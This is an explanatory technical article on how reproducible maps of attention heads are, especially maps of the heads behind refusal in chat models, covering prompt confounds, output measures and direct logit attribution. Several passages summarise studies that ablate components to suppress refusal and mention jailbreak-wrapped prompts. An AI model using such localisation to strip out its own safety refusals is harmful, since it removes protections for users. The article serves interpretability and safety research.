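# How stable attention-head circuit maps are across runs and attribution methods

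## What a circuit map of attention heads is and why two maps can differ

A circuit map of attention heads is a set of scores, one for each attention head in a language model, together with a short list of heads that a researcher selects from those scores. Each score estimates how much a head contributes to one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or refusing a harmful request. Researchers make these maps as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by analysing their internal computation. If a few heads produce refusals, developers could use a map to find those heads and monitor or strengthen them. This use depends on the list staying the same when someone makes the map again, but the list often changes.

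### Heads, the residual stream and circuits

Almost all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Later circuit studies build on the description of this design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

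Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$, called its attention pattern, over that position and the ones before it. The head converts the residual vector $x_j$ at each of these positions into a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$, mixes the values into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ stay fixed after training, while the pattern $A$ changes with the text. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, a raw score for each possible next token.

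The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the sum, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream, and a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They stress that the circuit found under this definition depends on how one draws the graph, selects edges and measures performance. A map of heads is coarser because it shows only the heads, without the MLPs or the edges.

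*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the standard example. It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers of 12, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper's main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts.

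Their circuit has 26 heads, and its main path works roughly as follows. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Four "S-inhibition" heads move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by layer and then head number) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

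The paper reports gaps in its account. Knocking out all three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The MLPs stayed running throughout, and the model could not do the task at all without those after the first layer.

### Score, average, select

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the making of a circuit as a statistical procedure. Their units are edges, but the same three steps produce a map of heads. The researcher computes a score $s(h, x)$ for each head $h$ on each prompt $x$, averages over $N$ prompts to get

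$$\hat{S}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(h, x_i),$$

and applies a selection rule, such as "keep the top ten" or "keep everything above 0.1". Every step involves choices that can change the outcome.

Many scores compare the model's output on a prompt with its output after one head's activation has been replaced with its activation on a second, altered prompt. The score therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the head. Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. If they had averaged over ordinary task sentences, the replacement would have preserved the information that a name appears twice, which is true of all those sentences, and heads that carry this information would have seemed less important.

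The definition of success also matters, even on a task this simple. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for the same model. Requiring the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary would probably produce a gap like this, and different sentence templates might too.

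Averaging hides differences between prompts. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, its mean effect is zero, the same as that of a head that does nothing. Averaging absolute values instead would rank it near the top. The average can also change with the share of prompts that use each template. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which circuits traced on single prompts of the indirect-object task fall into families, which suggests that some of the instability reflects differences between templates.

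Head scores are continuous, but selection either includes a head or leaves it out. Suppose a map lists the ten highest-scoring of 144 heads, and the tenth averages 0.210 and the eleventh 0.208. A shift of 0.003 in either score can change which head makes the list, even if the scores overall hardly move. Méloux and colleagues point out that a selection rule can in this way amplify small fluctuations into large structural differences. Two maps can therefore agree more closely in their scores than in their lists of heads, so a report that two maps differ should specify whether it is comparing scores or lists.

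### Five comparisons under one name

Researchers use the word "stability" for at least five different comparisons, and the agreement one should expect is different in each.

| What changes between the two maps | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one script, run twice | Exact, if prompts, batch size, hardware and software stay fixed |
| The code: two scripts for the same procedure | Equal up to rounding |
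| The prompts: a new draw from the same source | Equal up to sampling error |
| The scoring method | None guaranteed |
| The model: retrained from another random seed | None by head number |

Running the same script twice can produce different numbers. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying model outputs to this effect combined with parallel hardware, where the order of operations can change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this explanation is incomplete. It reports that the forward pass, the computation from text to logits, repeats exactly on identical input, and that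 in practice the numbers change because of the batch size, the number of prompts processed at once. A researcher who reruns a script on a smaller graphics card with smaller batches therefore cannot count on getting exactly the same numbers.

Scores that rely on gradients need more care because they also use the backward pass, which works back from the output to calculate how sensitive the output is to each internal value. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation of a widely used neural-network library, the faster attention routines are deterministic in the forward pass but not, by default, in the backward pass. A setting enforces determinism, but in its "warn only" form those routines print a warning and remain nondeterministic. If the script draws its prompts at random, the researcher must also fix the seed of every random-number generator it uses. Any difference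 that remains after all these precautions is a bug.

Two correct scripts for the same procedure may differ in the last digits. PyTorch does not guarantee that its attention routines give bit-for-bit identical results on the same input, since each adds numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the true answer, zero. Lower-precision number formats round more coarsely, and errors can build up over many layers, so the tolerance for comparing scripts should depend on the format. Rounding can swap two heads that are nearly tied at the cutoff, but it cannot plausibly move a head from third place to fortieth. A gap that large means the scripts do different things. They may read different token positions, or only one may apply the normalisation that precedes the unembedding.

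A new sample of prompts gives a new estimate of a head's average score. If the score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across independent prompts, its average over $N$ of them has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of an edge often has a standard deviation near half its mean. At that ratio, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 10% with 25. Heads whose averages differ by less than this can easily swap ranks. This reasoning applies only if both sets of prompts come from the same source. A head's true average may differ between requests about weapons and requests about fraud.

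Two scoring methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different effects. In the indirect-object circuit, a score that counts only what a head writes directly to the logits is high for the name movers and low for the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend. A score based on removing a head and letting the rest of the model respond also detects the S-inhibition heads, but it may understate the name movers because backup heads compensate for their loss. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish sensitivity to method ("robustness") from variation due to resampling data ("variance"). Attribution patching, however, uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, which directly swaps one activation for another, so a gap between those two methods is an error in the estimate.

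Two maps can differ because the models were trained from different seeds, which set their random starting weights. Training does not tie a role to a particular position in a layer, and swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Head 9.6 in one model therefore may not correspond to head 9.6 in the other. To account for this, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, pair each head with the head in the same layer of the other model whose attention patterns on the same prompts are most similar. Even after this matching, they found that heads in the middle layers were the least alike. Such differences come from training, so they are not evidence against the method used to make either map.

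### Why refusal is harder to localise

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the indirect-object task partly because the correct answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the sentences vary along controlled dimensions, neither of which is true of refusal.

A model can decline with "I can't help with that", with "Sorry", with a remark about the law, or by answering a safer question instead. To measure refusal as one number, a researcher can compute a refusal logit difference, which is the logits of tokens that typically open a refusal minus those of tokens that typically open a compliant answer, at the first position of the reply. The map then depends on which tokens are listed. A head that promotes "Sorry" gets no credit for it if the list omits that word, and "I" is a poor marker of refusal because it opens both "I can't" and "I can".

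Another approach uses the model's activations instead of words. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Arditi and colleagues (2024) derive a "refusal direction" in each layer by contrasting activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and keep the layer whose direction works best in validation. But recognising a harmful request is different from declining it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) maps the two separately, with "harmful detection heads" that attend more to the harmful word in a prompt and "refusal heads" that it identifies from the model's responses. Two maps of "refusal" may therefore list different heads because one covers recognising the request and the other covers declining it.

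Refusal also unfolds over many tokens. A model may open with sympathy and decline in the second sentence, so a score taken at the first token would miss the refusal. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the tendency to refuse in such models with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and found a sudden drop that it calls the refusal cliff. It also found a small fraction of heads that push against refusal. Maps made before and after the drop would describe different moments of the same response. Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks with fairly discrete linguistic rules and caution that instability may look different in open-ended generation, so their figures do not transfer directly to refusal.

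Finally, chat models receive a request inside a template of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Some templates switch reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to this empty section when the request is harmful, and removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. A script that omits the template gives these heads no empty section to attend to, so its map could miss them even if it used the same prompts, model and scoring formula as a script that includes the template.

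## Choosing the prompts and the output to measure

To make most maps of refusal heads, researchers run the model on prompts it should refuse and prompts it should answer, then look for heads that push towards refusal more on one set than on the other. Any other difference between the two sets can produce the same pattern, so a head that reacts to that difference can be mistaken for a refusal head.

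### Unrelated sets and matched pairs

The easy way to get two sets is to take harmful requests from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, which provides plenty of prompts on many topics. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful prompts from six benchmarks, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction dataset.

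Sets of harmful and harmless prompts can differ in much more than harm. "Write a tutorial on breaking into someone's phone" and "Suggest three dinners" differ in length, topic, grammar and alarming vocabulary, and a head could respond to any of these. Suppose a head adds 0.01 to the refusal logit difference for every token in the prompt, whether or not the request is harmful. If the harmful prompts average 40 tokens and the harmless ones 20, the head's average contribution is 0.2 higher on the harmful set. A head that adds 0.2 only when a request is harmful would get the same score.

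The two prompts in a matched pair differ as little as possible apart from the harm. "How do I read my messages without unlocking the phone?" becomes mildly harmful if "her" replaces "my". Both versions have the same topic, grammar and number of words, and neither contains an alarming word, so the length-sensitive head would now score zero. But if every pair made this swap, a head that tracks pronouns would look like a refusal head, so the edits need to vary from pair to pair.

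Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, chose JailbreakBench for this reason: it has 100 harmful prompts, each with a benign counterpart of similar sentence structure. Matching also reduces noise. If a head's score has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both sets, the difference between two unrelated averages over $N$ prompts has variance $2\sigma^2/N$. With pairs whose scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance is

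$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}.$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, 100 pairs give the same precision as 500 unmatched prompts per set. But the comparison also cancels whatever both versions share, so a head that pushes towards refusal on any question about getting into phones would drop out of the map, even if the model's refusals depend on it.

Researchers should check how well paired prompts match by counting tokens and other surface features. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which concerns moral judgement rather than refusal, reports that both versions have the same number of tokens in 64% of its moral pairs but only 15% of its control pairs, which are about other norms. Unequal lengths matter most when a method swaps activations position by position, because the positions no longer line up. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tabulates length and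 hedging words for both sides of its training pairs. The two harmful datasets were balanced, but in the control set the preferred response was 29% longer and had an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the other response never had one. Making a table like this for a set of refusal prompts takes minutes.

Some studies use no harmless prompts. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled each head on a harmful query and scored it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the head. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from the usual distribution suggests a move towards compliance. But the divergence doesn't show whether the model moved towards compliance or away from it. A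 head whose removal turns "I" into "Sorry", or makes the refusal more certain, also scores above zero, and so does a head that the model needs for any fluent reply. Adding harmless prompts would help to identify these general-purpose heads.

The choice of benchmark still matters when prompts are matched. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied blocks of MLP weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without that training and ranked the blocks by how much refusal they restored. For one model, the top four blocks, in order, were 3, 5, 2 and 6 on TwinPrompt and 3, 6, 7 and 4 on SGXSTest, both paired benchmarks. With only 30 harmful prompts from each, chance may explain part of the difference.

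### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Alarming words are the hardest confound to remove, because harmful requests tend to contain them. A prompt set can separate harm from alarming wording by including all four combinations. "How do I hack into her messages?" is harmful and alarming, and the "her" version of the phone question is harmful but plain. "How do I kill a frozen app?" is harmless but alarming, and the "my" version of the phone question is neither. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) crossed harm with wording, the model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them. Harm mattered far more than wording, but the wording effect was large enough to affect a refusal direction computed on such prompts.

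Two benchmarks supply controls. XSTest includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench includes harmless prompts designed to provoke needless refusals. A head that scores as high on these prompts as on harmful ones may be responding to vocabulary rather than harm.

That reading holds only when the model answers the prompt. If it wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a frozen app, a genuine refusal head should score high. Weng and colleagues therefore split the safe XSTest prompts into those each model refused and those it answered.

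### Labelling by category or by behaviour

A researcher can also label each prompt in the main sets either by its category in the benchmark or by whether the model refused it. If the model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything else, the two labels almost coincide, and the researcher cannot tell whether a difference between the sets comes from recognising harm or from refusing.

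Imagine one head that contributes 1 whenever a request is harmful and another that contributes 1 whenever the model refuses. Suppose the model refuses 96% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones.

| Comparison | Harm-detecting head | Refusal-writing head |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful minus all harmless | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Refused minus answered, harmful prompts only | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful minus harmless, answered prompts only | 1 | 0 |

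The two heads look nearly identical when compared by category, but holding either harm or behaviour fixed separates them completely. Real heads will not separate so completely, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives reason to expect a genuine distinction. It found that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, whereas activations after the closing template tokens cluster by whether the model refuses.

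Harmful prompts that the model answers are scarce: with 100 harmful prompts and a 96% refusal rate, there are only four. Jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusal, supply more cases, but the wrapper adds another difference between the sets. Behavioural labels also depend on the model. Weng and colleagues required at least 50 wrongly refused prompts per model for one experiment, so they left out Gemma3-12B, which had 29. Zong and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, and filtered the harmless ones in a similar way. For one model, this left 5 harmless prompts from TwinPrompt and 18 from SGXSTest. They caution that results on prompts filtered this way may not carry over to unfiltered ones.

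### Which output to score

The cheapest measure is the refusal logit difference at the first token of the reply. With several tokens on each side, someone must decide how to combine them. Weng and colleagues use

$$\log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c},$$

where $z$ is a token's logit, $R$ the refusal list and $C$ the compliance list. This equals the logarithm of the total probability of the refusal tokens divided by that of the compliance tokens. The largest logit dominates each sum. If "Sorry" has a logit of 10 and seven other refusal tokens have 0, the first term is almost exactly 10, while a plain average would be 1.25. The average has its own advantage: it is linear, so a head's contribution to it is easier to isolate.

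Their refusal list is "I", "Sorry", "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize" and "won't". The compliance list is "Sure", "sure", "Here", "here", "First", "To", "Step" and "Let's". Several of the refusal words rarely open a reply, so the ambiguous "I" probably accounts for much of the refusal signal at the first position.

To test how much the list matters, Weng and colleagues built others from the models' own replies. They took the first eight tokens of each reply, sorted the replies into refusals and answers, and ranked every token by

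$$s(v) = \log \frac{n_R + 0.5}{N_R - n_R + 0.5} - \log \frac{n_C + 0.5}{N_C - n_C + 0.5},$$

where $n_R$ of the $N_R$ refusals and $n_C$ of the $N_C$ answers contain the token $v$. For Llama3.1-8B they had 81 refusals and 208 answers. A token found in 60 of the refusals and 5 of the answers would score about 4.6. The halves keep the score finite when a count is zero.

Lists made this way reflect incidental features of the prompts. The longer compliance list for Qwen3-8B includes "sentence", "five" and "three", which seem to reflect what people asked for. The model's refusal list includes "instructions", which often appears early in a refusal but rarely starts one.

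Weng and colleagues compared four lists on three models. In 11 of the 12 cases, the MLP layers together contributed more to refusal than the attention layers did. Weng and colleagues conclude that their main results do not depend on the vocabulary, but this is less reassuring for a map of heads. In Qwen3-8B, the attention layers' combined contribution was −1.94 with the main list and +7.73 with the longer list built from replies. The sizes are not strictly comparable between lists, but the change of sign means that attention opposed refusal when measured with the main list and promoted it when measured with the longer one, even though the prompts and model were the same.

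A first-token score can miss late refusals, and it can also count a reply as a refusal when the model goes on to comply. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of models that accept images, describes ten replies that refuse in the first sentence and then supply the harmful content. The logit difference would presumably count all ten as refusals.

Projecting activations onto a refusal direction avoids having to choose which output words to score. The projection also varies smoothly, which is why Siu and colleagues use it to discard clearly redundant components before running slower tests. But any confounds in the prompts used to find the direction also affect the measurement. Projection can also fail to predict behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, two MLP layers wrote against the refusal direction, which suggests that erasing their output along it should strengthen refusal. Yet when the researchers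 left either layer out of the set they erased, the success rate at suppressing refusal fell by about 0.1.

Judging the whole answer is the closest measure of what people mean by refusal, but it is slow. Zhou and colleagues estimate that scoring every head of Llama-2-7b-chat from complete answers would take about 850 GPU hours, compared with 6 for their own score. The judgement is also usually yes or no, so it misses heads that make refusal slightly more likely without changing the verdict.

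Judges also apply different rules. Weng and colleagues had a language model count a response as compliance if it gave harmful instructions, even alongside a refusal. Zong and colleagues read the answers themselves, counted only explicit rejections, and put safe but evasive replies in a separate class. Garbled text is a particular problem because disabling heads can cause it. Zhou and colleagues count nonsense as a failed attack, whereas Siu and colleagues warn that incoherent output can inflate the attack success rate.

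A reasonable compromise is to score all the heads with a logit difference or a projection, then use judged answers to check the few heads the researcher selects.

### Template and token position

The chat template affects how often a model refuses harmful instructions. Llama3-Instruct-8B refused 96.0% of them with the tokens that normally follow the user's text and 58.9% without those tokens, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. For Llama2-Chat-7B the rate fell from 100% to 85.3%, and for Qwen2-Instruct-7B from 98.0% to 81.3%.

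Templates also add text that a researcher may not notice. Some insert a default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) when the script supplies none, and a template can also insert the current date. Libraries may add a start-of-text token automatically. Weng and colleagues found that two versions of Gemma-4 had different defaults for this token, so they turned off automatic insertion and added the token by hand. Only comparing the final token numbers can confirm that two scripts gave the model the same input.

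Researchers usually score refusal at the position whose output predicts the first visible word of the reply. In Llama3.1-8B, this is the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Qwen3 with reasoning switched off still has an empty reasoning section after that marker, so the reply starts several tokens later. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP layers' combined contribution to refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, rose by 11.5 between those two positions, reaching 16.7 where the reply begins. A script written for Llama and reused on Qwen would therefore miss most of this contribution.

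Measuring at an earlier token position can produce a map of how the model recognises harm instead of how it refuses, judging by how activations cluster at the two positions. Papers therefore need to state the position exactly. Siu and colleagues extract their direction at the last "post-instruction" token but describe measuring each component's contribution at the last "instruction" token, which, taken literally, is a different position.

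### Separate prompts for finding, tuning and testing

A ranking needs one set of prompts for scoring the heads, another for setting the cutoff and choosing the layer or word list, and a third for the final test. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads. If none had any effect and their scores were independent noise, the highest score would still be expected to be a little over three standard errors above zero. On new prompts, that head's expected score would be zero. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* describes the estimates on its original pairs as "inflated by selection" and tests the chosen heads on pairs it had not used before.

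The refusal studies vary in how far they keep these stages apart.

| Study | Prompts | What the researchers chose, and on which prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 256 training, 463 validation and 512 test prompts (harmful) | Components on the validation set; layer on the test set |
| Weng and colleagues | 100 matched pairs | Probes trained on 70 pairs and tested on 30; in one control, layers chosen on 50 and tested on 50 |
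| Zong and colleagues | Up to 30 per condition; later 100 harmful and 100 harmless | Blocks chosen and scored on the same prompts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three harmful benchmarks | In the query-level experiment, a head chosen and tested on the same query |

Siu and colleagues say that all their reported results come from a held-out test set, but according to their method section, they chose the layer by its success rate on "the full test set". This probably biased the results only slightly. At a success rate near 90%, 512 prompts give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a layer that clearly had the highest success rate would probably have it again on new prompts. Still, they could have used the validation set to choose the layer and kept the test set held out.

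Selection is a bigger concern in the block experiment. Zong and colleagues added one block at a time, always the one that gained the most refusals, and found that six blocks produced 64 refusals out of 100 while all seven produced 61. Selection alone could explain this difference, because the six blocks were chosen to raise the refusal count on those same prompts, whereas copying all seven involved no choice.

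Even a careful split leaves the choice of layers uncertain when the sets are small. Weng and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the MLP layers that write refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The rule selected layers 14–18 from 100 calibration pairs, but layers 22–23 when they reserved half the pairs for testing.

A split must also keep related prompts together, with both members of a pair in the same part and a request in the same part as its rewordings. Weng and colleagues used jailbreaks that are rewritten AdvBench requests, so they grouped prompts by the underlying request before dividing them. To find duplicates elsewhere, they standardised spacing, letter case and character encoding. This cut the replies available for building word lists from about 400 per model to 292.

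### What to save

To let someone else rebuild the set, a researcher should save:

- the exact text of every prompt, with its source, benchmark version, pair number and split;
- the rule for keeping or dropping prompts, the number dropped, and the seed that drew the sample;
- the model version and the full token numbers of each input, including the template and any system prompt;
- the position scored in each prompt;
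- the refusal and compliance tokens as token numbers (since "Sorry" with and without a leading space can be two tokens), and the formula that combines them;
- the model's replies, the generation settings, each label, and the judge's name and instructions.

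## Ranking heads by direct logit attribution

After choosing prompts and an output measure, a researcher has to score every head. The score that takes the least compute is direct logit attribution (DLA), which measures how far the vector that a head adds to the residual stream would alone move the refusal logit difference if it went straight to the output. One forward pass per prompt is enough to score every head in the model.

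### From a sum to a score for each head

At the position that predicts the first word of the reply, the final residual stream is a sum,

$$x = e + \sum_h o_h + \sum_\ell m_\ell,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the token at that position, $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ added and $m_\ell$ is the vector that the MLP in layer $\ell$ added. If the model has bias vectors, they are further terms in the sum.

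The model normalises $x$ before it computes logits. Llama and Qwen models divide $x$ by its root mean square $\rho$, which measures the typical size of its coordinates, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. If $\gamma$ is the vector of these weights, $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, the logit of $t$ is

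$$z_t = u_t \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot x}{\rho}.$$

For a refusal token $R$ and a compliance token $C$, subtracting one logit from the other gives

$$z_R - z_C = \frac{d \cdot x}{\rho}, \qquad d = \gamma \odot (u_R - u_C).$$

Because $x$ is a sum, so is the logit difference:

$$z_R - z_C = \frac{d \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_h \frac{d \cdot o_h}{\rho} + \sum_\ell \frac{d \cdot m_\ell}{\rho}.$$

The DLA of head $h$ is its term in this sum, $d \cdot o_h / \rho$. It is measured in logits, and a positive value means the head pushes towards refusal.

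With several tokens on each side, the researcher can average the rows for the refusal tokens, subtract the average for the compliance tokens, and proceed as before. The log-sum-exp measure that Weng and colleagues used is not linear, but it has an exact form that helps:

$$\log \sum_{r} e^{z_r} = \sum_r p_r z_r + H(p),$$

where $p_r$ is the share of the refusal list's total probability that falls on token $r$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of those shares. The first part splits by head. The entropy does not, but for a list of eight tokens it is never more than $\log 8$, about 2.1 logits. The shares change from prompt to prompt, so the direction $d$ changes too.

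### Three heads on harmful prompts

In a hypothetical model whose residual stream has three coordinates, the refusal-minus-compliance vector $d$ is (2, −1, 0), and the scale $\rho$ is 2 on harmful prompts.

| Component | Vector written | Dot product with $d$ | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 1, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Head B | (1, −2, 5) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Head C | (−2, 0, 1) | −4 | −2.0 |
| Embedding and MLPs | (0, −1, −4) | 1 | 0.5 |
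| Final residual stream | (2, −2, 2) | 6 | 3.0 |

Head B writes the longest vector but scores lower than head A, because most of head B's vector lies in the third coordinate, which has no direct effect on the logit difference. Head C's direct effect makes refusal less likely.

The order also depends on whether the researcher ranks heads by signed score or by absolute value, since B and C tie at 2.0 without the sign. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared the two rankings on a 12-layer model he trained using the GPT-2 small design. He scored single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Contributions against the predicted token typically totalled twenty times the net contribution, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancelled. He needed 53 components to reach 90% of the net when ranking by signed contribution, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute total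 when ranking by absolute value. Removing the top 16 by signed contribution lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, compared with 2.9 times for the top 16 by absolute value. A map of heads that promote refusal should therefore use the signed score and list heads like C separately.

### Handling the normalisation

The scale $\rho$ measures the size of the whole stream, so it depends on every component, but DLA holds it at its value from the unmodified run. If the researcher instead subtracts head C's vector and recomputes the scale, the stream becomes (4, −2, 1), its root mean square rises to 2.65, and the logit difference rises from 3.0 to 3.8. With the scale fixed, the logit difference would rise to 5.0, as C's score of −2.0 implies. Removing each of the four components in turn and recomputing the scale each time gives changes that add up to 5.3,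 although the logit difference is only 3.0. Fixing the scale makes the scores add up to the logit difference, but it ignores each head's influence on the scale.

The scale also varies between prompts, so the researcher should divide by it before averaging. Skipping the division would not change the order of the heads on a single prompt, but it would give prompts with a large residual stream more weight in the average.

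Many scripts multiply the weights $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix in advance, a step known as folding. Folding doesn't change the scores as long as the weights are applied exactly once. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, build their output direction this way, by subtracting one unembedding row from another and multiplying the difference by the final normalisation's weights. Omitting the weights can reorder the heads. Suppose the raw difference between the rows in the example is (1, −1, 0) and the weights are (2, 1, 1), so their elementwise product is (2, −1, 0). A script that omits the weights would score head A at 1.0 and head B at 1.5, which ranks them in the wrong order.

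Some models, including GPT-2, use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing and adds a bias at the end. The subtraction is linear, so the researcher can apply it to each head's vector separately. The bias adds a constant to the logit difference, separate from any head's contribution.

Centring the unembedding means subtracting the average row from every row. This matters when the score uses a single logit. Without centring, a head that raises every logit by 3 would appear to promote the chosen token, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Oskin centres for single tokens, and *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does the equivalent by subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary. Centring has no effect on a refusal logit difference because the average row cancels.

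These details are easy to get wrong, but adding up the scores provides a test. The scores of every head and MLP, plus the terms for the embedding and any biases, should sum to the model's logit difference on that prompt, up to rounding. Agarwal and colleagues checked in every case that the head scores in a layer add up to the score for that layer's attention. Their check would catch a mistake in dividing the output among heads but not a missing scale, which changes both sides equally, so the full sum must still be compared with the model's logits. Even then, a match shows only that the arithmetic is right for the chosen tokens and position.

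### Heads that act through later components

A head that contributes nothing directly to the logits can still affect them by changing what a later head or MLP does. Direct logit attribution doesn't measure this indirect effect, so it underestimates the importance of heads like the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit.

This problem especially affects refusal maps because the sum covers only one token position. If a head recognises a harmful word and writes to the residual stream at that word, its output is not one of the terms in $x$ at the end of the prompt. That output can reach the reply only if a later head carries it forward, and the later head then gets the score. A DLA map taken at the start of the reply therefore shows the heads that write the refusal, and could entirely omit heads that detect harm earlier in the prompt.

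Being close to the output does not guarantee a direct effect either. Agarwal and colleagues studied models that write the wrong plus or minus sign mid-calculation. They scored heads by DLA towards the wrong sign, then zeroed the output of selected heads. In Gemma-3-27B, the top-ranked head was head 4 in layer 60, near the end of the network, yet it scored only −0.00 on matrix determinants and −0.01 on integration by parts. On 73 new integration errors, zeroing that head raised the wrong sign's lead by 0.51 logits, and zeroing its neighbour, head 5, lowered it by 0.45. The researchers conclude that these heads act through later MLPs. Ranking Gemma's heads by DLA would therefore have meant ordering near-zero scores that were unrelated to what the heads do.

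The opposite error occurred in Phi-4. Head 33 in layer 36 scored +2.89 on determinants and +3.99 on integration, more than any MLP layer in that model. Zeroing it lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46 and 0.23 logits, and in a rerun the changes were +0.01 and −0.04. Other components may compensate for the missing head, but either way, the model did not depend on the head that DLA ranked first.

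The same mismatch appears in a much larger model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examined how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. For the 45 components with the largest direct effects, it measured how swapping their activations for others changed the correct answer's logit. This total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly from its influence on later heads.

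### Late layers get too much credit

Direct logit attribution also favours late layers, because it ignores indirect effects and early heads can act through more later layers. Oskin found that components in the later half of his 12-layer model had about twice the direct contribution of those in the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 from the earlier half.

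Oskin gives the overcrediting of late layers as a factor of 0.53, which seems to be the ratio of the removal effects, 1.1, divided by the ratio of the contributions, about 2. On that reading, a unit of direct contribution in a late layer had a little over half the effect of a unit in an early one. With 64 components removed, the factor was 0.65. He also reports that the bias does not always appear in models trained by other people, so researchers could not use these factors to correct results from another model.

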